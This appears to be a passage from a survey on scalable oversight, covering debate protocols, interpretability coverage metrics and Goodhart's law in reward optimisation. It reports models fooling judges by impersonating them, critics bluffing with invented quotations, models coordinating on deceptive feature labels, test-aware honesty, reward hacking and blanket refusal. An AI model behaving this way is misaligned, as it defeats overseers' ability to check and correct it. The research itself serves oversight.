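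A more cooperative protocol than debate may suit weaker judges. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models settle their differences step by step, and the judge checks the agreement they reach. This protocol beat debate by 6.3% with the weakest judges but lost by 3.7% and 2.8% with stronger ones. The risk is that both models agree on a falsehood and no opponent points it out to the judge.

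These results have mixed implications for superhuman systems. As models improve, the critic's advantage over a human judge should grow, which satisfies one of Elasky and colleagues' conditions. But the judge must still be able to check what the critic says, which will get harder as the arguments become more difficult.

### Training with debate

Most debate experiments use models without further training and measure the verdicts, but the full proposal is to train models to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained models this way at Google DeepMind, using competition-style mathematics. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model wrote solutions and critiqued them, while a weaker model judged whether the final answers were correct. The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement.

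Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. Its reward went up while its accuracy went down, and by 60% of the way through training, almost all its solutions contained comments impersonating the judge or a critic. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between those two.

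That resembles the performance gap recovered, but the lower figure comes from the same strong model trained without a critic, while Burns and colleagues used a weak teacher's performance. The gap is also under five points, which makes the ratio unreliable. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on accuracy not collapsing. Developers can't tell when to stop training if nobody knows the right answers.

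In early runs, the critic won almost every debate by writing at great length, until the researchers limited it to 150 words. With a deliberately weakened judge, it often bluffed and invented quotations even under a word limit. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, debate training will probably lead the critic to manipulate the judge unless developers add such limits. But a short critique may leave out what a judge needs to understand a subtle error.

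### One number for different protocols

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) proposes comparing protocols by *agent score difference*, which is how much more reward a model gets for arguing for the true answer than for the false one. Judge accuracy is a poor basis for comparison because a judge can be accurate without doing any oversight. If a model argues for the true answer 90% of the time, a judge who believes everything it says will be right 90% of the time.

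Suppose the reward is the probability that the judge gives to the model's answer. The trusting judge gives 100% to true and false answers alike, so the difference is zero and the model gains nothing by being honest. A more sceptical judge might give 80% to a true answer and 40% to a false one. With the same mostly truthful model, this judge would put an average of only 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 60% = 78% on the truth. The sceptical judge is less accurate, but it rewards a true answer 40 percentage points more than a false one, which matters more if developers are going to train on the verdicts. Calculating the score still requires known answers, and the average can be positive even if lying earns a higher reward on some questions.

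In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) instead estimate how oversight changes as the overseen system grows more capable relative to its overseer. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger opponent, and rate both with the Elo system used in chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the points. For each game, they plot models' skill against their general capability. The fitted line is flat while models are too weak to play, then rises, and flattens again once they have mastered the game.

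They use these curves to study *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. For a system 400 general Elo points ahead of the first overseer, the estimated success rates are:

- 51.7% for Debate
- 13.5% for Mafia, a game of finding hidden traitors
- 10.0% for Backdoor Code, in which the overseer looks for deliberately planted flaws
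- 9.4% for Wargames

The rates fall further for stronger systems. Even the best rate would be alarming if a failure meant losing control of a superhuman system. The rates aren't directly comparable across games, because each game's rules affect how often the overseer wins. For example, a coin toss gives each side of a two-sided debate a 50% chance, while an overseer who guesses where a flaw lies in a program will usually be wrong. The estimates for very capable systems also assume that the fitted lines continue beyond the models tested.

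A single capability gap may not be the right thing to plot. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school mathematics against judges of different quality. Models tended to fool their judge less thoroughly when the judge was better at telling right answers from wrong ones (a correlation of −0.69). The correlation with the gap between model and judge was weaker (−0.30). The twelve combinations of model and judge were too few to separate the two explanations, and in nearly all of them the judge was at least as large as the model. If the judge's skill matters most, keeping the gap between generations small won't be enough to keep oversight reliable.

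### From these experiments to superhuman systems

In all these experiments the judge's weakness is partly artificial. Khan and colleagues hid a text from the judge, and Kenton and colleagues in one test stopped the judge from reasoning before it answered. A person judging a superhuman system would instead lack the necessary concepts or be unable to follow all the steps. Kenton and colleagues also note that their judge and debaters have similar designs and training data, unlike people and AI systems. They add that the experiments may resemble real development more closely if each generation of models judges the next.

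Known answers help researchers in ways that don't show up in the final score. Kenton and colleagues had the correct answers, so they could see that an unrestricted critic was winning by manipulation. On a fuzzy task, such as judging whether a safety argument is sound, the same critic might look very effective. A protocol that researchers have adjusted on checkable tasks may therefore fail on fuzzy ones without anyone noticing.

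The debaters also rarely try to defeat the process. Carro and colleagues assigned one debater a false statement to defend, but a model with its own aims might attempt much more. Kenton and colleagues told their models to give wrong answers or mislead the judge. The models soon learned to ignore the instruction during training, because solving the problem was an easier way to win. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, since a prompt is easier to abandon than a goal acquired in training.

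### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

People have already found one kind of argument that a deceptive model could use. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes tests with human debaters and judges in which a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the *obfuscated arguments* problem and had no fix for it.

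A judge can't read all of a very long argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that even an AI system may be unable to write out every step in a form that people can check. The debaters therefore split a claim into smaller claims, the opponent picks one that is false, and they split that one again until they reach a claim the judge can check. This works only if the opponent can tell which smaller claim is false.

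Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, use prime numbers to illustrate the difficulty. Suppose a dishonest debater says a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Fast tests can show the honest debater that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater then divides the possible values of the smaller factor into 1,000 ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, but finding it means searching for the factor, which is far harder than testing whether the number is prime. If the honest debater guesses, her chance of picking the false one is 1 in 1,000. A judge could run the fast test herself in this case, but for many real questions she would have no such test.

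Changing the rule to favour whoever alleges a hidden flaw wouldn't help, because a dishonest opponent could make the same allegation against any long, correct argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply with *prover-estimator debate*, in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, splits the claim into parts, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true. The prover then picks a part whose probability seems wrong, and the debate continues there. For the 600-digit number, the estimator can give each range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. Across 1,000 ranges, those probabilities imply one false claim on average, so the estimator can reject the conclusion without knowing where the error is. To win, the dishonest prover would have to show that one of the probabilities is badly off, which requires finding the factor.

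The protocol requires honest arguments to be *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts must not overturn the conclusion. The argument about ranges fails this condition, because raising every probability from 99.9% to 100% turns "not prime" into "prime". A correct argument with a thousand equally necessary steps could also fail it. How much this limits the protocol depends on how many of the true claims that people care about have a stable argument, which a proof about the protocol can't settle. The protocol also doesn't remove the need to combine correlated evidence, which Bowkis and colleagues see as a separate obstacle.

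The guarantee also assumes that both debaters play close to their best strategies, which they may not learn to do in training. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to play prover and estimator on reading-comprehension questions. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear improvement, and its prover barely changed its behaviour. Provers often produced smaller claims that were barely related to the original one. Guan and Hou attribute these failures to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models learn from this kind of training, but the task may have been too hard for models this small. The debates were also short and contained no deliberately hidden flaws, so the experiment doesn't show whether the protocol would stop an obfuscated argument.

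## What does automated interpretability coverage measure?

In debate and similar protocols, overseers judge what a model writes, while interpretability researchers study the computations that produce the writing, hoping to find problems that never show up in the answers. A large language model has too many internal parts for people to inspect by hand, so researchers use AI models to explain the parts and score the explanations. *Coverage* is the share of parts whose explanations score above a set threshold. It looks like a good measure of partial progress because it starts near 0% and seems to have a clear end point at 100%.

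### How researchers score an explanation

The simplest *unit* to explain is a neuron. A neuron produces a number, called its activation, for each token (a word or piece of a word) the model processes. It "fires" when that number is above zero. Many neurons fire on several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so some neurons respond to more than one concept.

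A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that tries to separate the shared concepts. Researchers train it on the activations from one layer of the model, and it approximates each list of activations x as a weighted sum of fixed directions:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each direction dᵢ belongs to one *feature*, fᵢ is how strongly that feature fires on the current token, and b is a constant. Training lowers the *reconstruction error*, the squared distance between x and the approximation. It also penalises the total strength of the features, which keeps most of them at zero. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied an SAE that turns 3,584 activations in Google's Gemma-2-9B into 16,384 features. Ideally each feature stands for one concept, such as mathematical terms or misspelt words.

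Neurons and features go through the same process:

1. An AI model reads passages in which the unit fires strongly and proposes an explanation, such as "days of the week".
2. Another model, which sees only the explanation and some passages, predicts how strongly the unit fires on each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the predictions are no help.

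This is called *simulation*. A score of 0.8 leaves 36% of the variation in the unit's activity unexplained (1 − 0.8²). Methods that need less compute use yes-or-no questions. In *detection*, the scoring model predicts whether the unit fires anywhere in a passage. In *fuzzing*, it is given a passage with some tokens marked and predicts whether those tokens fit the explanation.

### How coverage depends on what people count

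For a threshold τ, the formula is simple:

coverage = units that score at least τ ÷ all the units counted

In May 2023, Leike's team at OpenAI published explanations of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Over 1,000 of the explanations scored at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) puts the number above 0.8 at about 1,700, or roughly 0.6% coverage. Leike's team also reported that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting.

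Coverage depends heavily on the choice of threshold, unit and denominator. Suppose, for example, that a layer has 1,000 neurons, and an SAE divides its activity among 4,000 features, of which 1,000 never fire.

| What people count | Explained | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons that score at least 0.8 | 5 of 1,000 | 0.5% |
| Neurons that score at least 0.5 | 60 of 1,000 | 6% |
| Features that score at least 0.8 | 1,200 of 4,000 | 30% |
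| The same features, ignoring those that never fire | 1,200 of 3,000 | 40% |
| The same features, weighted by how much they fire | 25% of all activity | 25% |

All five figures describe the same layer, and the last three use the same explanations. None of the feature figures accounts for reconstruction error, because whatever the SAE fails to capture has no feature and is not counted in the denominator.

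Weighting matters in practice because a few features account for a large share of an SAE's activity. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined more than 600 SAEs, most with thousands of features. The ten features that fired most often accounted for a median of 7.8% of the activity on each input. To test explanations, they had a language model use each one to rank three passages by how strongly the feature fired. The model ranked them correctly 61.8% of the time for the most active quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest, where guessing would succeed one time in six. Because of this small difference, a plain count gives the SAE a slightly higher score than a weighted one would.

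An SAE can also raise coverage by splitting one concept into several features. With one explained feature and one unexplained feature, coverage is 50%. If a larger SAE splits the explained feature into nine narrower ones, coverage rises to 90%, although the other feature is still unexplained. Some of these splits are arbitrary. In the SAE that Kim and colleagues studied, one feature fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "static", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Each explanation looked fine until an expert compared the two features.

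Coverage also depends on which model writes the explanations. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often text written to match an explanation made the feature fire. For one layer of Gemma-2-9B, the default explanations on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, scored 21%. With Gemma unchanged, GPT-5's explanations scored 39%, and those of a model trained for the job scored 46%. OpenAI saw it as an advantage of the method that explanations should improve as AI does. Better explanations are real progress, but coverage, like many of the safety scores Ren and colleagues studied, can rise just because somebody built a more capable model.

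Coverage is hard to track over time because studies measure it differently. Three experts using the DECODE system put the share of well-explained features in the Gemma SAE at between 45% and 51%, compared with OpenAI's figure of 0.6% three years earlier. The two figures are not directly comparable, because OpenAI counted neurons across a whole model that passed a numerical threshold, while the experts counted features in a single layer that they judged to be well explained.

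Each of those experts also gave a final label to only about 100 features, and a classifier extended their judgements to the other 16,000 or so. Kim and colleagues compared the results with a set of 233 features that one of them had labelled with an AI model's help. The experts' own labels matched that set's labels moderately well (0.60 to 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but the classifier's matched them poorly (0.23 to 0.29), so "about half" is a rough estimate. Automatic scores alone did worse in one important respect, because they passed 58% of the features with no coherent pattern as well explained.

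### Are high-scoring explanations correct?

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of OpenAI's explanations that scored at least 0.8. They generated sentences containing things each explanation covered, and searched a large body of text for other words on which the neuron fired. On average, the neuron fired in 64% of the cases the explanation covered, and the explanation covered 50% of the cases in which the neuron fired. One "days of the week" neuron fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. The explanations did carry information, since randomly paired explanations and neurons showed no match. But they came from the top-scoring 0.6%, and within that group, explanations with higher scores weren't more accurate.

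OpenAI scored each explanation on ten passages, five in which the neuron fired most strongly and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000", with the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the explanation is wrong, but the score suffers only if one of the random passages mentions 2001. If one passage in a thousand does, the chance that any of the five will is about 0.5%. So the score is a poor measure of how well an explanation fits rare cases, which are often the ones that matter for safety. For example, a feature that seems to track polite refusals might also fire in a few unusual situations where the model is planning something else.

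In a second test, Huang and colleagues checked whether the model *uses* the concept in a neuron's explanation. For a neuron that supposedly represents years, they would give the model "The year after 2023 is" but replace the neuron's activation with the one it has when the year in the prompt is 2000. If the model relies on that neuron for the year, its answer should change to 2001. They ran tests like this on groups of neurons whose explanations mentioned numbers, verbs, times or places. Choosing neurons by their explanation scores changed the model's answers about as much as choosing them at random, except for numbers, where it did somewhat better. Choosing neurons whose activity correlated with the concept worked far better for every category.

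Neurons themselves may be part of the problem. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron altered the model's behaviour in the expected way, and it usually took changes to hundreds. That is a reason to prefer other units, but the score still failed to detect the problem. OpenAI had itself listed the limitation that its explanations described when a neuron fired but not what the firing did. For example, a neuron that fires on full stops might help the model capitalise the next word or count sentences.

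### What scores look like when there is little to explain

A valid indicator should give no credit for empty strategies. One way to check this is to remove what the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models whose internal weights were random numbers. In many settings, the explanation scores and reconstruction measures were similar to those for trained models.

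Even a random network passes on information about the words it receives, so an SAE can find a feature that fires on a particular word. "Fires on this word" explains that feature very well, but it describes the text more than the model. Finding out what a model learned in training therefore requires comparing its coverage with that of a random network of the same size. Heap and colleagues recommend making this comparison routinely and also measuring how abstract the features are.

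The other check is to remove the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. The site had cut most of the firing passages to 17 tokens around the point where the feature fired most strongly, so the peak was the ninth token in 91.3% of them. In non-firing passages, the ninth token was almost never marked. Chen tested a rule that ignores the explanation and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on firing and non-firing passages, was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the AI models that had read the explanations.

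The 0.979 score depends on an inference about which tokens were marked. Neuronpedia hadn't stored the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the program's code and had to infer which version the site had used. If the marks in non-firing passages were instead at random positions, the rule would score 0.880, and chance could explain its lead. A different rule that only counts the marks, regardless of their positions, scored 0.969.

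Chen's result also doesn't show that the AI scorers used the shortcut. In a smaller sample, each scorer judged 16 passages where the ninth-token rule gave the wrong answer, and got 14 or 15 of them right. Chen didn't find that the shortcut changes which features look best, either. One AI scorer ranked 49 features on the stored passages and again on ordinary text without the position cue, and the two rankings were fairly similar (a correlation of 0.73). With only one scorer and 49 features, though, the test could have missed changes in the order of some features.

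On that ordinary text, the scorer's simulation score averaged 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Explanations can therefore contain real information that a fair test can detect. The shortcut undermines the level of a score, which coverage depends on. If a rule that uses no explanation can reach 0.98, passing a threshold of 0.8 on the same passages proves very little. Chen's remedy is to publish the best such rule's score next to every explanation score.

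### Would the same features pass twice?

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, asked a more basic question in July 2026, which was whether scores stay the same when researchers repeat the measurement. They varied four settings that ought to be minor: the collection of text, the random draw of passages from it, the model that writes the explanations, and their exact wording. They then compared the effects with those of switching between three SAE designs, which is the kind of difference that researchers use the scores to detect.

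Together, the settings mattered more than the design on all four scoring methods and both models tested. For simulation scores on the smaller model, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation and the design for less than 7%. Some of the effect of changing the text may be legitimate, because a feature for computer code will look different on Wikipedia, but that doesn't explain differences between two random draws from the same collection. On three of the four methods, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance.

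Average scores hardly revealed any of this, and coverage can hide it too. Suppose every feature in an SAE has a true score of 0.7, and the draw of passages adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. About 16% of the features will then reach a passing threshold of 0.8 in any one draw. A laboratory that repeats the measurement will get about 16% again and may conclude that its figure is reliable. But only about 2.5% of the features would pass in both draws, and none has a true score high enough to pass. Researchers can easily fix this by scoring each feature on several draws and counting only those that pass consistently.

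van der Ben and colleagues tested only whether the scores are consistent, and a consistent score can still be wrong. Rewording the explanations changed simulation and detection scores fairly little, which is mildly encouraging, since those scores should depend on what an explanation means. Fuzzing scores changed a lot.

### Scoring a whole mechanism

Explaining every unit separately would not show how they work together, so researchers also look for *circuits*, small sets of connected parts that produce a particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right person's name. Coverage here means how much of the behaviour the circuit accounts for, usually measured as *faithfulness*. Researchers replace the signals from everything outside the circuit, for instance with zeros or signals from another prompt, and check how closely the output matches the full model's.

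Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the more faithful of two circuits of the same size is also the better one. They judged "better" mainly by how often a circuit gave the full model's answer on new prompts. Across four automated search methods and four language tasks, the worse circuit was scored as more faithful in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. A more thorough search can't fix this, because the better circuit was already among the candidates and was scored as less faithful.

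Most of these mistakes were small. When choosing by faithfulness led to the worse circuit, that circuit was on average only one or two percentage points worse. The gaps were much larger when the researchers replaced outside signals with zeros. In that setting, on a task about completing a range of years, with circuits made by editing a known one, choosing by faithfulness led to the worse circuit in 53% of pairs, and that circuit was on average 26 points worse.

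Geng and colleagues think the replacement itself causes the mistakes. Cutting a circuit off from the rest of the model changes the inputs its parts receive, so a circuit can score well because it works on those artificial inputs. They tested this on 100 persistent mistakes by restoring some of the original signals, and in 96 of them the score then favored the better circuit. This is good evidence for their explanation, although they chose the cases and tried up to 50 restorations on each. Their standard for a better circuit also involves replacing outside signals, so it doesn't directly show how the intact model works either.

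### Google DeepMind's year of reconstruction error

Interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They hoped that SAEs would eventually turn any activation into something people could read, which would have made many other problems easier. They mostly judged progress by how low the reconstruction error was for a given number of active features. The work went well by that measure, as the method scaled up to very large models and new designs lowered the error.

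In hindsight, the team thinks it made significant tactical errors. An SAE with no reconstruction error would have been wonderful, but nobody expected one, and nobody could say how useful a smaller error would be or how small it needed to be. After months of improving SAEs, the team knew little more about whether they were useful.

The team learned far more from trying to use SAEs. For example, contrary to the researchers' prediction, a classifier built on a few readable features generally didn't hold up better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary one. Attempts to use SAEs to remove specific knowledge from a model also went poorly. The team then cut back its SAE research, and it now advises testing interpretability methods on concrete tasks.

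This is the team's own account, and it gives few numbers. Still, the researchers had good reason to want their tool to succeed, which makes their negative verdict more credible. Reconstruction error was a surrogate measure that improved, but for months nobody checked whether the outcome changed with it.

In each of the tasks that changed the team's mind, however, the researchers already knew what they were looking for. In that situation, it is usually better to collect examples of the thing and study those directly. The team concluded that SAEs weren't useful enough to justify the field's investment in them, not that they were useless.

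### The case for coverage

SAEs seem to be good at finding things that nobody was looking for. The same Google DeepMind team credits them with helping to show that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or place, and that models sometimes plan ahead. In another experiment, SAEs helped investigators uncover a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model.

Most alignment indicators can't reveal problems that nobody anticipated. An honesty test covers only the lies its designers thought of, and a test with planted flaws covers only the flaws someone thought to plant. Someone reading explanations of a model's features can notice a problem without knowing about it in advance. The explanations don't have to be very accurate for this purpose, because a false lead wastes only an afternoon. If an explanation suggests that a feature fires when the model is being tested,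 a researcher can check by looking at more passages and by changing the feature's activation to see what the model does.

For this kind of search, more coverage is better, and even 50% could be valuable, because a single confirmed feature is enough to show that a problem exists. Showing that a model has *no* hidden problem is harder, because the problem might be in the half without good explanations. It might even be more likely to be there. OpenAI pointed out that some neurons may represent concepts that people have no words for, and those concepts will be the last to get a good score. Kim and colleagues also cite experiments in which language models coordinated to write deceptive labels for features. If the explainer has the same fault that researchers are looking for, it could give the most important feature a harmless explanation, and that feature would still count towards coverage.

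## Why can an indicator fail once people aim at it?

A laboratory that tries to raise its coverage or its performance gap recovered (PGR) may weaken the link between the number and the goal. This problem is known as Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that an observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) recount in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* that Keith Hoskin later reworded the idea and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern made it popular: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

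The rule has many exceptions, although Strathern's wording allows none. Aiming at an indicator may cause nothing worse than disappointment, or it may leave people further from the goal than if nobody had tried. The outcome depends on what kind of error the indicator has and who is trying to raise its value.

### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which the link can break.

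*Regressional* failure comes from noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best one. Similarly, if researchers compare fifty training methods by PGR, the top score probably reflects both a good method and luck, and that method will tend to score lower on a second test.

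*Extremal* failure happens when optimisation pushes a system outside the range in which people observed the link between the indicator and the goal. For example, among ordinary models, those that refuse more harmful requests may be better at recognising harm. But the simplest way to refuse 100% of harmful requests is to refuse every request, and a model that does so may not recognise harm at all.

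*Causal* failure happens when someone changes the indicator in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a teacher who changes her pupils' grades without teaching them anything. Similarly, researchers who split well-explained features into narrower ones raise coverage without understanding the model any better.

*Adversarial* failure involves another agent with different goals. According to a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. An AI model that recognises an honesty test and tells the truth only during the test would be such an adversary.

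The post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is too broad and that regressional failure isn't what the original law was about. Both objections have some force. The adversarial category identifies who causes the failure but not how, since an adversary can work through any of the other mechanisms. Regressional failure comes from noise, which doesn't make the link between indicator and goal collapse, because anyone who knows how noisy a test is can discount the winning score.

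The mechanism at work is often hard to identify. If a model does well on an honesty test and then lies to users, it may have scored well by luck, faced unfamiliar questions from users, been trained on the test or recognised that it was being tested. Ulurmak and Kurban therefore treat the four categories as candidate explanations, each needing its own evidence.

### Ordinary noise

The simplest mathematical model is

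M = G + ξ

where M is the indicator, G is the goal and ξ is the error. Suppose that G and ξ are independent, follow normal distributions and have averages of zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that the goal to expect from a score of m is then

E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ))

If the goal and the error vary equally, the expected true value for a score of m is m/2. A training method that scores 3 should have a true value of about 1.5, which is still well above the average of 0.

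Choosing the top scorer from a larger pool of methods tends to raise both its true value and the gap between its score and that value. With both standard deviations at 1, the best of 100 methods will score about 3.5 and have a true value of about 1.8. The best of 10,000 will score about 5.4 and have a true value of about 2.7. The gap grows from about 1.8 to 2.7, but the extra search is still worthwhile.

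The indicator also becomes worse at ranking the top scorers as selection gets stricter. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the correlation between M and G within this group falls towards zero, though very slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case "benign" because the goal keeps improving anyway.

They also let the error depend on the goal. If a is the variance of the goal, b that of the error and c their covariance, the expected goal among methods scoring above a high threshold m is about

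m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

This is negative only if a + c is negative, which means the indicator and the goal were negatively correlated from the start. So in the normal model, an indicator that starts out useful never becomes harmful, however hard people push it. Cases where pushing harder makes things worse need an explanation from outside this model.

### The measured curve

Gao and colleagues found such a case in reward models, which stand in for human raters when companies train a language model. They replaced the raters with a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth, so they could measure how optimising against a reward model affects the true goal. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these comparisons and then optimised a language model against each proxy.

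They optimised for the proxy score in two ways. In *best-of-n*, the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which compares the optimised model's probabilities with those of the original. With d as its square root, the gold score R followed these curves:

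- *Best-of-n:* R = d(α − βd)
- *Reinforcement learning:* R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the gold score climbs at first, and β sets how fast further optimisation erodes the gain. With invented values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2, which takes about 150 answers. It falls back to zero, the original model's score, at d = 4, which takes about 24 million answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

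"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes most of the decline in the gold score to extremal failure. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a proxy may reward length even where it no longer helps. Larger proxy models and more data raised the gold score. Penalizing movement away from the original model had much the same effect as stopping optimization early.

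Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment on a larger scale in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach. This peak score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the relationship is strictly proportional, this 500-fold increase in data raises the peak by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

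The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar declines with training methods that skip the separate reward model. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before.

The decline is not inevitable, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that adds the same constant to every answer's true score gets every score wrong but ranks the answers correctly, so optimising it does no harm. The paper's survey of possible curves includes steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery.

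The gold model also stands in for people, so these experiments leave out the errors people make. Developers who train on real feedback usually see only the rising proxy score unless they pay for new human judgements.

### Heavy tails and dependent errors

One possible cause of a decline is an error with a *heavy tail*, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. Wealth has a heavy tail, while adult height has a light one, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average person.

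Suppose that the true quality of training methods is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and that a test usually measures it to within half a point. But one method in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the test that adds between 20 and 1,000 points to its score. The top-scoring tenth of methods still has an average quality above 9. Among 20,000 methods, though, the top scorer almost certainly exploits the flaw. The size of the bonus determines which of the exploiting methods scores highest, so that method's expected quality is about 5, the same as for a method picked at random.

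Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove general versions of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), and El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove related results about the ranking of top scorers. The table gives the main cases when the error is independent of the goal.

| Tails | What happens under very strict selection |
|---|---|
| Goal and error both light | The goal keeps improving, if it has no upper limit |
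| Error heavy, goal light or bounded | The expected goal falls back to its average |
| Both heavy, goal heavier | The indicator becomes an almost perfect guide |
| Both heavy, error heavier | Among top scorers, higher scores go with lower values of the goal |

The last result can occur even though the error doesn't depend on the goal, because with a heavy tail, errors above a higher threshold tend to exceed it by more. Suppose the passing score is 100. A method with a true value of 0 needs an error of at least 100 to pass, while one with a true value of 10 needs only 90. For one typical heavy-tailed distribution, errors large enough to pass exceed the required amount by an average of 50%. When they pass, the worse method therefore scores 150 on average and the better one 145.

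An indicator can correlate closely with its goal and still be a poor basis for picking a single winner. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that when errors are heavy-tailed and the goal is bounded, an indicator with a correlation of 0.99 can safely be used to select the top 14% or so, but no smaller group. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. This rule is too pessimistic when the goal is also heavy-tailed. In one such example, selection became unsafe only at about the top one in four million.

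Keeping a model close to its original version doesn't solve the problem either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward has a heavy tail, a model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward while barely changing. It can answer almost every question as before and very occasionally produce an answer with an enormous score.

They examined two open reward models to see which kind of tail real ones have, using tens of thousands of random or model-written texts and a search for high-scoring text. They found that the rewards looked light-tailed, but couldn't rule out rare extremes. They therefore think the decline Gao and colleagues saw came from errors that *depend* on the goal, because the features that win undeserved reward also make answers worse.

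An indicator's errors can depend on the goal even if they average zero at every level of the goal. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, only the scores of middling answers contain errors, so the highest scores go to middling answers with large positive errors instead of to the best answers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct another such case, where results on the goal get worse without limit as selection gets stricter.

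Lighter-tailed errors aren't always safer, either. In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors go with low values of the goal. Doubling the required score cuts the expected goal to a quarter with one heavy-tailed error, but to a sixteenth with a lighter-tailed one. They built this dependence into the example, so it shows that the effect is possible but not how common it is.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can predict the point where optimisation turns harmful, and that developers should therefore limit how hard they optimise general-purpose AI. Gao and colleagues did predict part of their curve, but only because they had gold scores to fit it to. Nobody has such scores for systems more capable than their overseers, so the argument is strong for those systems. Maier and colleagues' further claim, that serious harm is plausibly the default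 under strong optimisation, has weaker support, because the theorems show which errors would cause such harm but not how common those errors are.

### When credit for progress is harmless

In a 1998 reinforcement learning experiment, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle earned extra reward for progress towards its destination. It learned to ride in circles, because it collected the reward each time it approached the destination and lost no reward when it rode away.

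A year later Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that a different kind of extra reward avoids this. Wiewiora (2003) states their theorem in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. Every state s has a *potential* Φ(s), a number for how promising it is. Moving from s to s′ earns, on top of the ordinary reward,

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, the value today of one unit of reward a step later. Under standard conditions, any strategy that is best with this extra reward is also best without it.

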